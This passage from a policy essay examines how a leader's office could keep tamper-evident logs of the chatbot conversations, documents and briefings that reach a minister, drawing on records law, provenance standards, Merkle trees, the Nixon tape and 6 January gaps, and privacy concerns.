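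The agency then excludes personal files, which include work-related material that someone keeps only for convenience. Many AI products can log a user's questions and answers. If an employee turns that feature on to help her remember, and neither shares the log nor uses it to make decisions, it is probably a personal file. In the memo's example, an employee researching a white paper asks an AI platform preliminary questions with the log switched on. The focus of her assignment changes and she never uses the answers, so they are probably not records and she can delete them. In another example, an agency keeps a log of everything its employees do on its AI platform, then uses one employee's entries to investigate possible misuse. Those entries become a record because the agency has used them in its business.

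Finally, the agency decides how long to keep whatever counts as a record. It can destroy material needed for less than 180 days once it has no further use for it, unless it must keep the material to meet a financial or legal obligation. It can destroy an intermediary record, meaning one used to produce a later record, as soon as the later one exists. The AI model's first draft of the March briefing paper is the part of the upstream chain that an auditor would most want to see, but if this rule applied to the minister's office, staff might be able to delete that draft on the day they finished the paper.

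The National Archives has good reasons for this approach. The statute does not treat everything an agency receives as a record, and officials have long been allowed to throw away rough notes that nobody else saw or relied on. A question typed into a chatbot and then forgotten is much like those notes. There are also practical reasons that the National Archives does not give. If every prompt had to be kept, agencies would have to store and search enormous numbers of trivial ones, and officials might avoid asking useful but embarrassing questions if they expected someone to read them later.

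Asad Ramzanali and Margaret Mullins (2026) object in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances* that agencies effectively insulate their decisions from oversight when they fail to create records of their interactions with AI. One reply is that the memo already covers the serious cases, since a conversation can become a record if officials rely on it in making a decision. An official who copies a chatbot's recommendation into a decision memo, for example, should not treat the conversation as disposable.

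That reply works for advice the official knows she used, but it works badly for influence. She is the person best placed to say whether a conversation affected her decision, but the evidence from choice blindness and AI persuasion suggests that she may not know. Suppose she spends several evenings asking a chatbot what a state owes to people who cross its border without permission. She saves nothing to an agency system and tells nobody about the conversations. Three months later she recommends stricter border controls and cites the latest figures on crossings. Her recommendation is a federal record, but the conversations almost certainly are not, even if they are the reason she made it.

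Record-keeping rules favour material that people circulate, file or cite. An official whose priorities are gradually changing may do none of these things, so a private conversation that changes the official's mind is among the exposures least likely to be preserved. Ramzanali and Mullins are right about the risk to oversight. But keeping every prompt typed on a government system would only partly solve the problem, because officials can also use private phones.

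### Chatbot logs that became public

Whether outsiders can read an official's chatbot conversations also depends on where the official works. In March 2025 New Scientist used the UK's freedom of information law to obtain ChatGPT queries that Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had made in his official role. In December 2026 a city manager's chatbot logs became public in the US state of Georgia, where the open records law covers local government. A similar request for a sitting president's conversations would fail under the Presidential Records Act. Federal agencies can also resist requests. According to the Freedom of the Press Foundation, the US housing department withheld over 100 documents about its use of AI, claiming that prompts were privileged.

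### Logs kept by AI systems

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their working life, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems perform. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, policing, migration and the courts. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses one must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

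These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU technology law, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of what people use them for, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act would do little to help the minister's auditors. Its list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence how people vote, but not a general-purpose chatbot that a minister consults about policy. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Where the logging duty applies, it covers events that help people monitor the system, so a log could comply without containing the text of any conversation. Six months might also be too short, since the minister's priorities took about that long to change.

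All of these rules document official business or check that people and machines are working properly. None were designed to explain why a leader's values changed, but an auditor could still use them to identify dates, names and some of the documents, as the table shows.

| Channel | Who records it | What they keep | For how long | Who may inspect it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president's meetings and calls | White House diarist | Times, names and whether the president placed the call | Indefinitely, unless the president or Archivist disposes of it under the Act | The president while in office; the public 5 to 12 years after the term; courts and committees sometimes sooner |
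| Papers for the US president | Staff secretary and Office of Records Management | Memos, comments and decisions | As above | As above |
| Official messages on White House staff's private accounts | The sender, by forwarding a copy | The full message | As above | As above |
| Visitors to the US president | Secret Service | Name, time and person visited | As above | As above, unless the White House publishes the logs sooner |
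| US intelligence analysis | The agency that writes it | Citations and notes on the reliability of sources | Depends on the agency's records schedule | Readers with the right clearance |
| US clearance holders' foreign contacts | The employee, by reporting to the agency | The person and the kind of relationship | Depends on the agency's records schedule | Security officials |
| UK ministers' outside meetings | The minister's department | Date, name and purpose | No fixed limit | Anyone |
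| US agency staff's chatbot conversations | The agency, if it decides they are records | Prompts and answers used in official business | Sometimes less than 180 days | The public on request, with exemptions |
| High-risk AI systems in the EU | The system's provider and the organisation using it | Automatically logged events | At least six months | The provider, the user organisation and regulators |
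| A leader's private chatbot conversations about values | Usually nobody in government | Usually nothing | The chatbot company's settings decide | The leader and perhaps the company |

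## Building the log

To explain a change in the minister's priorities, her auditors would need more than existing government records contain. They would have to know each item's content and source, and what her staff and software had left out. They would also need some assurance that nobody had since edited the record. Established computing methods can trace sources and detect edits, and researchers have recently proposed audit trails for AI systems.

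### What to write down

Log entries for chatbot conversations need the most detail, because auditors can tell little from a chatbot's name about how it produced an answer. Musk's changes to Grok in 2025 altered its political answers, but the product kept its name. An entry should therefore identify the model, its exact version and the operator, the organisation that runs the service. It should include the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator gives the model and that users normally cannot see. It should also include the full exchange, any documents the system retrieved while answering, and any notes it had stored from earlier conversations.

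*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) shows the need for this detail with a hypothetical bank whose chatbot points a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to find out which version was running, which instructions and settings were active, and who had approved them. Organisations often scatter this information across configuration files, tracking tools and email threads. The paper proposes that organisations keep every version of their prompts, document indexes and safety policies, and record who changed each one and when. If the operator of the minister's news digest had rewritten its system prompt in February, these records would let her auditors compare the old and new instructions.

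Chatbot conversations also branch. A user who dislikes an answer can reword the question or ask the chatbot to try again, and the first answer may then disappear from view. Conventional logs are designed for a single sequence of events. *VCT* (2026), a system for producing verifiable transcripts, instead links each question and answer to the one it followed, so the record can hold several branches. If the minister asked for four versions of an answer and kept the last, the log should contain all four, because she may have read them all.

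| Exposure | What to record | What the office may be unable to recover later |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversation | Model and version, operator, system prompt, settings, retrieved documents, stored memory, every question and answer | The system prompt and memory as they stood that day; a model version the company has withdrawn |
| Document | Author, drafts, editors and their changes, sources, AI tools the author used | Deleted drafts; web pages that have since changed |
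| Conversation with a person | Who took part, when, for how long and on what subjects | The subjects, once the people involved have forgotten them |
| News digest or feed | The items it contained, their order, the rules for choosing them, and the items it passed over | The items it passed over |

An office that runs its own AI model can fill in all the chatbot fields. An office that uses a commercial service can save the conversation, but it may not know the system prompt or the exact model version if the company keeps them private. In that case, the office would have to obtain them by contract.

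When a minister talks with a person, a recording would give an auditor more information than a list of subjects, but people speak less freely when they are being recorded. A list of subjects would still be a large improvement on a call log, which leaves them out. A private secretary should write the list the same day, because by July the minister might remember an April call as being about whatever she now cares about.

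Every entry should distinguish between sending an item, opening it and reading it. Suppose the office sends the minister a 40-page paper, and she opens it on her tablet for two minutes and writes a question beside a chart on page 2. The log would then contain good evidence that she read page 2 and none that she read the other 39 pages. If the office logged the whole paper as read, auditors could attribute a change in her position to a paragraph she never read. The best evidence of reading is something the reader did with the content, such as writing a note in the margin or asking about it in a meeting. A tablet could also time how long she spent on each page, but that would be much more intrusive, and a page can stay open when no one is reading it.

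### Recording the upstream chain

An office can record where an item came from, or its provenance, using PROV, a standard published in 2013 by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) describes provenance using three types of thing. An entity is anything whose origin is worth recording, such as a report. An activity, such as writing, happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and may be a person, an organisation or a piece of software. PROV also defines relations between them, for instance that an activity used an entity or that one agent acted on behalf of another.

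Suppose the minister's aide asks a chatbot for evidence about smuggling routes. The chatbot retrieves a report by a foreign research institute and summarises it. The aide puts the summary in a memo, which the minister reads. In PROV, the chain looks like this:

| Statement | What it means |
|---|---|
| wasAttributedTo(report, institute) | The institute wrote the report |
| used(summarising, report) | The chatbot took in the report |
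| wasAssociatedWith(summarising, chatbot) | The chatbot did the summarising |
| actedOnBehalfOf(chatbot, aide) | The aide asked for the summary and keeps some responsibility for it |
| wasGeneratedBy(summary, summarising) | The summarising produced the summary |
| wasDerivedFrom(summary, report) | The report affected the summary |
| used(writing, summary) | The aide drew on the summary while writing |
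| wasAssociatedWith(writing, aide) | The aide did the writing |
| wasGeneratedBy(memo, writing) | The writing produced the memo |
| wasDerivedFrom(memo, summary) | The summary affected the memo |
| used(reading, memo) | The minister started on the memo |
| wasAssociatedWith(reading, minister) | The minister did the reading |

An auditor starts from the minister's reading and works back to the memo, the summary, the report and the institute. The minister may remember only that her aide sent her a memo. The times attached to the statements can also rule out sources, since a source cannot affect an activity before the activity begins using it. If the aide finished the memo on 9 March and the chatbot first retrieved the report on 10 March, the report did not shape the memo through that chatbot.

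The two "wasDerivedFrom" statements are the hardest to establish. Moreau and Missier use the example of a painter who mixes a colour but never applies it to the canvas. The same activity used the paint and produced the picture, but the picture does not derive from that paint. Similarly, the chatbot may have retrieved three reports and drawn on only one. Software can record all three retrievals automatically, but somebody has to judge which report affected the summary, and PROV has no rule for making that judgement.

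The auditor will therefore want to know who made that judgement. PROV lets people group provenance statements into a bundle with its own author and date. If the aide's account of how he wrote the memo conflicts with the chatbot operator's records, the log can keep both bundles and show whose they are.

PROV also has no specific way to describe why someone took a course of action, according to earlier research quoted in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026). The chain above would show that the aide relied on a foreign report about smuggling, but the auditor would have to ask him why he looked for one.

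Some items arrive with part of their history attached. Content Credentials, a standard developed by technology and media companies, add a signed record to a photograph, video or other file showing how it was made and edited. The signature shows who vouches for the record, but the record can still be false, and taking a screenshot usually removes it. Not every item needs this much proof. Goldhaber observes in *A Knowledge Commons for the 21st Century* that a bare assurance about a source is enough for some topics, while more serious matters can justify anything from a staked reputation for honesty to a cryptographic guarantee.

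### How far back to trace

The institute's report had sources as well, and AI may have written some of them. The most ambitious proposal for following such chains is in *Design Sketches* (2025) by Forethought, a research organisation that studies how society could prepare for advanced AI. *Design Sketches* suggests software that would split a document into separate claims and trace each claim's citations back to the original data. The software would also estimate connections that nobody had cited, score the reliability of every source, and detect circular citations. A leader may find a figure more convincing because it appears in three papers, when all three took it from the same place.

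Forethought sees no obvious technical obstacle to building this, but expects it to be hard to start because the full system makes most sense at large scale. A leader's office has an easier task because it can require its own staff to use the software. Forethought's concerns about cost and the accumulation of errors still apply.

Both grow with every step back. In December 2025, Forethought estimated that a high-quality AI model could assess a tweet and write a note about it for 1 to 10 cents. Suppose checking one source costs the same, each item draws on five sources, the software identifies a source correctly 95% of the time, and 200 items reach the leader each day.

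| Steps back | Sources to check per item | Cost per item | Cost per day | Chance that one complete path is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | $0.05 to $0.50 | $10 to $100 | 95% |
| 2 | 30 | $0.30 to $3 | $60 to $600 | 90% |
| 3 | 155 | $1.55 to $15.50 | $310 to $3,100 | 86% |
| 4 | 780 | $7.80 to $78 | $1,560 to $15,600 | 81% |

A government could afford three steps, and probably four. The real cost would be lower, because many items share sources. Accuracy is a bigger problem than cost, because almost one path in five contains a mistake by the fourth step. A human could check the paths that turned out to matter, but not all 156,000 sources a day.

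The chain from source to leader may also break at the chatbot. A South Korean journalist asked Joanna Bryson, who researches the ethics and governance of AI, about presidents who consult chatbots. In *Can a president consult an AI oracle?* (2026), she replied that there is no reason to believe a chatbot's answer came from the source it cites. People can still check whether the source supports the answer, and she wants institutions to set aside resources for doing so.

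Her objection is strongest when a chatbot answers only from its training, because its citation may be just a plausible guess, like many of the explanations that Nisbett and Wilson studied. If the system retrieves documents and answers from them, the log can at least record which ones. That record shows that the model had a document available, but the document may have made no difference to the answer, like the unused paint. Forethought is therefore too optimistic in describing tracing as easy in this case.

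The log should record separately which sources the chatbot cited, which documents it retrieved, and which of them somebody later judged to have affected the answer. An auditor could test that judgement by asking the same model the same question with one document removed. This would be possible only if the office had kept the other documents and the system prompt, and if the old version of the model was still available. Forethought suggests treating an answer that nobody can trace as a weak source, which would give operators a reason to make their systems easier to audit.

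Solozobov proposes limiting cost by keeping different amounts of evidence for different decisions. Every decision gets a basic timestamped record, decisions that exceed some threshold get a sample of their context, and high-stakes decisions get full records. This makes sense for a bank that approves thousands of payments an hour, but it works poorly for a leader. The minister's late-night conversations about what a state owes its citizens involved no decision, so they would get the least detailed record.

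A better way to save money is to capture any records that may soon disappear immediately, and leave most of the tracing until an audit. The institute's published report will probably still exist in July, and an auditor can follow its footnotes then. The office needs to save the chatbot's system prompt, the retrieved passages and the aide's drafts the same day, because they may be gone by the next week.

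### Omissions

The chatbot that compiled the minister's news digest could have changed her priorities by no longer choosing articles about hospitals, even if the digest contained nothing false or slanted. If the log held only the digests, auditors would notice that hospital stories became rare after February, but they could not tell whether the chatbot had dropped them or newspapers had stopped publishing them.

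The log therefore has to include what was available but did not reach the leader. Suppose that in both January and March, 400 articles were available each day, 40 of them about hospitals. The digest contained ten articles a day. Over 20 working days in January, 20 of its 200 articles were about hospitals, the same proportion as in the full set. In March, only one was. The supply of hospital news had not changed, so the selection must have changed. The change may be innocent, since an official might have asked for more news about the border, but auditors now have grounds to check the chatbot's instructions.

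PROV can represent this with what Moreau and Missier call a collection. Their example is an archive, where someone records which documents the archive held at any given time, as well as each document's history. Storage would be cheap, since 400 articles a day, at about 5 kilobytes of text each, come to less than a gigabyte a year.

Staff also filter what reaches a leader. An aide who controls the minister's diary can decline a request from a hospital director, and an official can keep sending a paper back for revision until it is too late to matter. The office could log declined meetings, calls that staff did not put through and papers they held back, with the name of whoever decided. Aides may resent this, because ordinary decisions about a busy person's time could later be read with hostility. But controlling what a leader sees gives staff a great deal of influence, and a log of only what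 the leader received would show almost none of it.

No office could log everything a leader might have seen. The 400 articles came from news services that somebody had chosen, so the list omits stories those services didn't carry. For a chatbot answering from its training, there is no list of the points it could have made. Auditors could get some idea of what was left out by putting the same question to other systems. Bryson does something similar when an answer is hard to find, trying several independent models, preferably from different countries. If four other systems mention the cost to hospitals and the minister's chatbot never did, the omission is worth investigating.

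### Detecting later changes

The office can make the log tamper-evident with a cryptographic hash function, which turns any file into a short code called a hash, often 32 bytes long. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to construct two different files with the same hash.

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which each hash covers the new entry and the hash before it:

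- hash 1 = H(entry 1)
- hash 2 = H(hash 1 + entry 2)
- hash 3 = H(hash 2 + entry 3)

Here H is the hash function and the plus sign means joining two pieces of data. If an aide alters entry 2, hash 2 no longer matches, and neither does any later hash. An aide with full control of the computer could recalculate them all, so somebody outside the office has to hold a copy of the latest hash. If that copy differs from the hash the office produces in July, someone has changed the log.

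Proving that one entry belongs to a chain is slow, because the office has to supply a hash for every later entry. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining hashes in pairs. With eight entries, the office first hashes each entry. It then combines the hashes of entries 1 and 2 into a new hash, does the same for 3 and 4, and so on, which leaves four hashes. Pairing those leaves two, and pairing again leaves one, called the root. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the root, as transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* illustrates with a log of four records.

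Suppose an outside auditor holds the root and wants proof that entry 3 is in the log. The auditor hashes entry 3 and asks the office for three more hashes. The hash of entry 4 lets the auditor calculate the hash for entries 3 and 4. Combining that with the hash for entries 1 and 2 gives the hash for entries 1 to 4, and combining that with the hash for entries 5 to 8 gives the root. If the result matches the auditor's copy, entry 3 is in the log and unchanged since the office calculated the root.

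A proof for a log of eight entries needs three hashes because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8, and each doubling of the log adds one more. For a log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries, the proof needs 20 hashes, which take up 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. An office that logged 200 exposures and 400 available articles a day would take almost five years to accumulate that many entries. With a chain of the same length, the proof for a randomly chosen entry would average about 17 megabytes.

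*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reported a similar saving. For a log of 80 million events, a chain might need 800 megabytes, while the paper's tree-based prototype needed 3 kilobytes. Merkle proofs also help keep a log secret, because the auditor in the example sees only entry 3 and a few hashes.

The log also grows, so its root changes with every new entry. Auditors need proof that the July version still contains everything in the March version. Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, provides this with a second type of proof. *RFC 9162*, by Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, gives an example in which four hashes are enough to show that a log of seven entries still begins with the same three.

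Crosby and Wallach warn that a dishonest operator can defeat these checks by showing different versions of the log to different people. They propose that auditors compare the roots they receive, or that the operator make each root public. A leader's office could send the root every hour to the national archive, a court and the legislature's audit office. The root would not reveal the log's contents. Somebody must also examine the log, because tampering goes undetected if nobody does. An aide can still change entries logged since the office last sent a root.

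The log needs outside recipients because the leader's office has its own interests. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a scheme for recording what AI agents do, criticises a widely used Amazon logging service for assuming that Amazon can be trusted, which fails when the operator is a party to the dispute. A leader's office would be a party to almost any dispute about its own log.

### False and missing entries

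None of these proofs shows that an entry was true when someone wrote it. If the aide spends an hour with the minister on border crime and logs the subject as "hospital budgets", the false entry will pass every check. Crosby and Wallach acknowledge that a malicious user could insert garbage. Their system guarantees only that nobody can secretly hide or alter an event after it has been correctly logged.

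The proofs also don't show that the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and fabrications in the log that an AI agent's own software kept about the agent. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, whereas a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. Leaving an event out doesn't break the chain, because an event that nobody entered has no hash.

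This makes some findings much easier to support than others. Suppose the aide says he never discussed the border with the minister in March. One authentic entry recording such a conversation can refute him. If the log is intact but has no such entry, auditors still cannot confirm his story unless some independent record would have shown the conversation had it taken place.

Two gaps in White House records illustrate the difference between altering a record and never making one. On 20 June 1972, three days after the Watergate break-in, Richard Nixon's secret recording system taped his meeting with his chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman. When prosecutors later obtained the tape, 18 and a half minutes of it contained only a buzz. According to a prosecutors' memo, *Proposed Outline for Use in Questioning Richard Nixon* (Denny, 1975), Haldeman's notes show that the meeting dealt with several subjects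 and that the buzz covered only the part about Watergate.

Nixon's secretary, Rose Mary Woods, said she might have accidentally erased part of the tape during a phone call of about five minutes. A court-appointed panel of experts found that someone had operated the recorder's controls by hand to erase at least five separate segments, and that no known method could recover the speech. Nixon's later testimony did little to settle who was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nixon testimony sheds little light on missing tape mystery*.

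A hash made in 1972 would have exposed the erasure on the Nixon tape, but the buzz already revealed it. The investigators needed a second copy to recover what was lost. A leader's office should keep a second copy of its exposure log somewhere its staff cannot reach. The investigators did have a good record of who had held the tape, because Secret Service agents noted removals on whatever paper they had, including pieces of paper bags. Denny found no evidence that they had missed any. The tape had been in Woods's custody for about six weeks before anyone reported the gap. An exposure log should likewise record who opens it and when.

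The records for 6 January 2021, when Trump's supporters stormed the Capitol, have a different kind of gap. They list no calls to or from Trump for seven hours and 37 minutes, from 11:17 a.m. to 6:54 p.m., according to CBS News' *White House records turned over to House show 7-hour gap*. Investigators looked into whether they had received the complete log, but an official review found no missing pages, according to a source familiar with the matter cited by CNN (2022). The calls were probably missing because Trump had used phones that did not go through the White House switchboard.

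If that is right, a hash chain over the switchboard log would have verified. Other records from that afternoon were also thin. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump sat in dining room for hours on Jan. 6* (2022) reported that, according to a member of the investigating committee, there was no official record of what Trump did in the White House dining room, where he stayed from 1:25 to 4 p.m., and the chief White House photographer was told to take no photographs.

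Outsiders recovered some of the missing calls by comparing sources. The National Security Archive (2022), a private research group, assembled a timeline from press reports, court documents and the official records. The timeline lists an 11:20 a.m. call with Vice President Mike Pence and an early-afternoon call with House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy. Neither appears in the call log or the president's diary. An 11:17 a.m. call appears in the diary but not in the call log. The diary doesn't identify the other person, but court documents suggest it was Senator Kelly Loeffler.

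The office could routinely compare the log with other records. If the chatbot service has a record of 312 conversations in a month and the log contains 309, somebody should find the other three while people still remember them. The log could also number its entries and add one every hour even when nothing has arrived, so that auditors can tell whether there was nothing to record or the recorder had failed. These measures work only for channels that somebody is already recording, so they would miss a conversation on a phone the office didn't know about.

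### Existing schemes for AI systems

Several of the recent schemes would supply part of an exposure log, but all start from an AI system, and none was designed to track what reaches a leader.

| Scheme | What it records | What a leader's log would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Ojewale and colleagues | Model versions, data, settings and approvals throughout an AI system's life | Documents, conversations with people, and evidence of what the leader read |
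| Solozobov | The inputs, rules, authorisation and human overrides behind each automated decision | Advice that leads to no recorded decision |
| *VCT* | Questions and answers, including abandoned branches | Everything outside the chatbot |
| *Agent Flight Recorder* | The actions of AI agents that use tools over long tasks | What people did with the results |
| Mushkani | People's contributions to an AI system and the changes that followed | Influence in the other direction, from the AI system to a person |

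Solozobov compared more than 25 formats for recording automated decisions and found that no single format covered all four of the AI model, the rules applied to its output, the other systems involved and the human oversight. Solozobov's own format is meant to cover all four, but when a machine-learning model makes the decision, it records who authorised the model's use and omits the model's internal reasoning. An office would probably have to combine several schemes, using something like *VCT* for conversations, Ojewale and colleagues' trail for the systems behind them, and PROV to connect both with memos and meetings.

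The scheme closest to a causal-history audit comes from urban planning. In *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation*, Mushkani (2026) proposes a Participation Ledger that would let members of the public check whether their contributions changed an AI system. It links each contribution, such as a complaint or a workshop comment, to a specific change in the system and to tests that anyone with access can run before and after the change. Mushkani points out that tamper-evident logs protect a file's history but cannot represent influence, a gap the ledger is meant to fill.

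Even in AI development, a link between a complaint and a change shows that somebody connected the two, but not how much of the change the complaint caused, since the developers may have been planning it anyway. Before-and-after tests show what the change did, because engineers can run the old and new versions of an AI system on the same questions. The minister's auditors have no comparable test, because they cannot observe what she would have done over the same six months from January without the March briefing paper.

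## Privacy, privilege and state secrecy

A log detailed enough to explain why the minister changed her priorities would also contain who advises her, what she asks a chatbot in private and which arguments persuade her. Her advisers might stop speaking freely if they were recorded, and the log would include people who never agreed to be in it, such as her doctor. Foreign intelligence services would want to steal it, and her opponents would want to leak it. Careful design can address many of these problems, but some of the safeguards make the log less useful to an auditor.

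### Whether advisers would still speak freely

Many governments keep advice confidential because they fear advisers will be less frank if they expect their words to become public. In the United States, executive privilege lets a president withhold some communications from courts and Congress. During Watergate, Nixon claimed that this privilege was absolute. In 1974 the Supreme Court accepted that people who expect publicity "may well temper candor with a concern for appearances", but ruled that courts must weigh the privilege against other needs.

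*Nixon v. Administrator of General Services* (1977), the case over Nixon's papers, is more useful for judging an exposure log. Under the law he challenged, government archivists would go through 42 million pages and 880 tapes, return his private material and keep the rest. Nixon argued that this would make future advisers less frank. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected his argument by seven votes to two. It agreed that the privilege outlasts a presidency, because advisers need assurance for longer than a few years. But archivists had already done the same job for earlier presidents' libraries, and nobody had suggested that it harmed confidentiality, even though advisers must have known that an archivist might one day read their memos.

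The U.S. Supreme Court's ruling on Nixon's papers supports keeping a log and letting trusted professionals read it in confidence. An audit would go further than the archivists' sorting of those papers, because auditors would read the records to work out how a leader came to think something. Nixon had also left office, and the Court noted that a former president needs the privilege less than a sitting one. An audit held within months of a priority shift would usually concern a leader still in office, who would have a stronger claim to confidentiality.

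British law protects a similar space for private discussion through two exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Section 35 covers the development of government policy, communications between ministers and the running of a minister's private office, which is probably where an exposure log would be kept. Section 36 covers other information if a minister or another authorised person reasonably believes that releasing it would inhibit frank advice. In both cases a department can normally refuse a request only if the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in release.

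The Information Commissioner, who rules on disputed requests, usually sides with the department on section 35. A witness quoted in the Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Oral Evidence Session 20 January 2016* (2016) said this happened in 69% of central government decisions in 2014 and 83% in 2015. So a British minister could tell her advisers that the log would probably stay secret, but could not promise it.

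Researchers say there is a chilling effect when people hold back because others may be watching. Whether this happens is partly a factual question. The Constitution Unit at University College London looked for a chilling effect in British government, in research that included interviews with 100 people about central government. The Independent Commission on Freedom of Information's *Note of meeting between Lord Burns and Professor Hazell, Constitution Unit, UCL* (2015) records how the unit's Robert Hazell described the results to the commission's chair. Ministers strongly believed that freedom of information had a chilling effect. Officials' views were more balanced, and Hazell had found no strong evidence that the law directly caused one. Record-keeping had got worse, but he thought tighter budgets and the move to electronic records might explain it.

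In *Disruptive or beneficial?*, Worthy and Hazell more bluntly called the chilling effect a myth. Hazell's more cautious statement fits the evidence better, because officials can only report in interviews whether they think they hold back, and people may be no better at noticing when they hold back than at noticing what changed their minds.

Politicians seem to react differently from officials. Worthy (2025), in *As the Freedom of Information Act turns 20*, still found no chilling effect among officials, some of whom thought they would get into more trouble for lacking a record than for having one. But he described several senior politicians who had avoided or destroyed records. Vaughan Gething, later the first minister of Wales, told colleagues in a group chat that he was deleting its messages because they could be disclosed under a freedom of information request. The risk of disclosure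 had evidently not stopped the group from talking fairly freely, but it led him to delete the record.

The closest thing to an experiment on a log with delayed release comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates. In 1993 its chairman, Alan Greenspan, warned Congress that releasing transcripts would make the committee's meetings "nearly unproductive". The committee settled on releasing them after five years, according to LSE's *Enhancing the Fed's transparency didn't hurt its deliberations* (2017). *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) used software to compare what members said before and after the change. It found evidence that members prepared better but also avoided views that made them stand out. The benefit seemed to outweigh the harm.

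A transcript misses whatever people say before the meeting. Calomiris (2020) argues that Federal Reserve policymakers now settle embarrassing disagreements outside meetings. The Federal Reserve's governors cast 208 dissenting votes between 1957 and 2013, only four of them after 1993. Other things changed in those years too, so the transcripts may not be the cause, but the drop is what one would expect if a record drove disagreement into private conversations.

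All this evidence concerns what people say and write, but an exposure log would also record what a leader reads and asks, and the evidence for a chilling effect on reading is stronger. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a former US intelligence contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was monitoring internet use on a huge scale. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) covers views of 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell by about 19% after the revelations, from 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

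Views of Wikipedia's terrorism articles fell by over 30% immediately after the Snowden revelations, according to a statistical model that allowed for the earlier trend. Without the article on Hamas, which had very heavy traffic during two conflicts in Gaza, the fall was just under 25%. Views grew by about 41,000 a month before the revelations and shrank by about 26,000 a month afterwards. Penney could not use a true control group, since online surveillance potentially affected everyone. But views of articles about US security forces fell much less, according to The Standard's *Traffic to Wikipedia terrorism entries plunged after Snowden revelations, study finds*.

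Wikipedia readers differ from ministers, but a minister has more to lose from an embarrassing question. If she knows a log will record it, she might not ask a chatbot whether her best-known policy has failed. A sealed log may therefore discourage her from asking questions more than it discourages her advisers from speaking frankly. A long seal and strict access rules would help if she trusted them, but nobody appears to have tested this on leaders.

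### Family, doctors and constituents

A log could also capture messages from people who, unlike advisers, did not choose to work for a leader. A constituent may write about her son's schizophrenia. A minister's husband may text her about a row with their daughter, and the minister's doctor may send test results to the phone she uses for work.

Nixon raised this objection too, arguing that archivists would see messages between him and his wife, daughters, doctor, lawyer, clergyman and close friends. The U.S. Supreme Court accepted that presidents keep some right to privacy in personal matters unconnected with their public acts. But the private items were a very small part of the collection, and nobody could separate them from the official ones without looking through everything. The justices compared this screening with wiretapping, in which investigators inevitably overhear innocent conversations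 and have to keep such intrusion to a minimum.

An office that is starting a log can intrude less than Nixon's archivists did, because it can sort entries as they arrive. For conversations with a doctor, lawyer, priest or relative, it could record only the date, the person and whether public business came up. It could remove names and medical details from constituents' letters and keep the argument. This is probably the right approach, but it leaves gaps where influence may be strong. If the minister's husband persuaded her to care about the border, the log might show only that they discussed public business that day.

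Data-protection law would also limit what an office in Europe could keep. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation and the UK's version of it, a public body can hold people's data without their consent if it does so for a public-interest task that the law gives it. Stricter conditions apply to information about health, religion and political opinions, all of which are common in a politician's correspondence. The office would normally have to tell people that it held information about them, and they could ask for a copy, though there are exemptions.

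The hardest requirements to meet are collecting no more personal information than necessary and keeping it no longer than necessary, because an exposure log collects material before anyone knows whether it will matter. National security exemptions would cover some entries, but a minister's change of mind about hospital funding isn't automatically a security matter. A government would do best to pass a law that states the log's purpose, who may open it and when entries expire. In the United States, the Privacy Act of 1974 regulates federal agencies' files on individuals, but courts have generally held that it doesn't cover the president's immediate staff.

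A leader's conversations with chatbots have less legal protection than many users assume. In November 2025, FBI agents searching a Dallas mansion seized devices containing 31 documents that Bradley Heppner had produced with Claude to prepare for meetings with his lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026). In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor the rule protecting lawyers' preparations for a case kept the government from inspecting them. It was the first decision of its kind, and Bloomberg Government thought the reasoning would extend to some services that companies buy for their staff.

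Other courts may not follow that ruling. A Texas court protected a person's consultations with ChatGPT in a commercial dispute, according to the Israeli journalist Amiram Gil (*התייעצתם עם AI לפני שפניתם לעו"ד. תצטרכו לחשוף את השיחה?*, 2026). By September 2026, no court had published a ruling on whether public records laws cover officials' conversations with chatbots, according to the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition (*Are the government's conversations with AI accessible under public records laws*, 2026). The city of Colorado Springs had just refused to release its mayor's chatbot conversations, partly on the ground that they were part of the deliberative process, which treats a chatbot rather like an adviser.

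Companies also reserve the right to share conversations. In a privacy lawsuit, OpenAI argued that a user had accepted terms saying it might disclose her prompts to third parties, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Pushes Judge To Throw Out Privacy Suit* (2026). If the minister uses an ordinary commercial chatbot, the company probably already has a record of her late-night conversations. This weakens the privacy objection to logging them, because a sealed government copy could be much better protected than the company's. But a second copy would still increase the risk that somebody steals the conversations.

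### A target for spies

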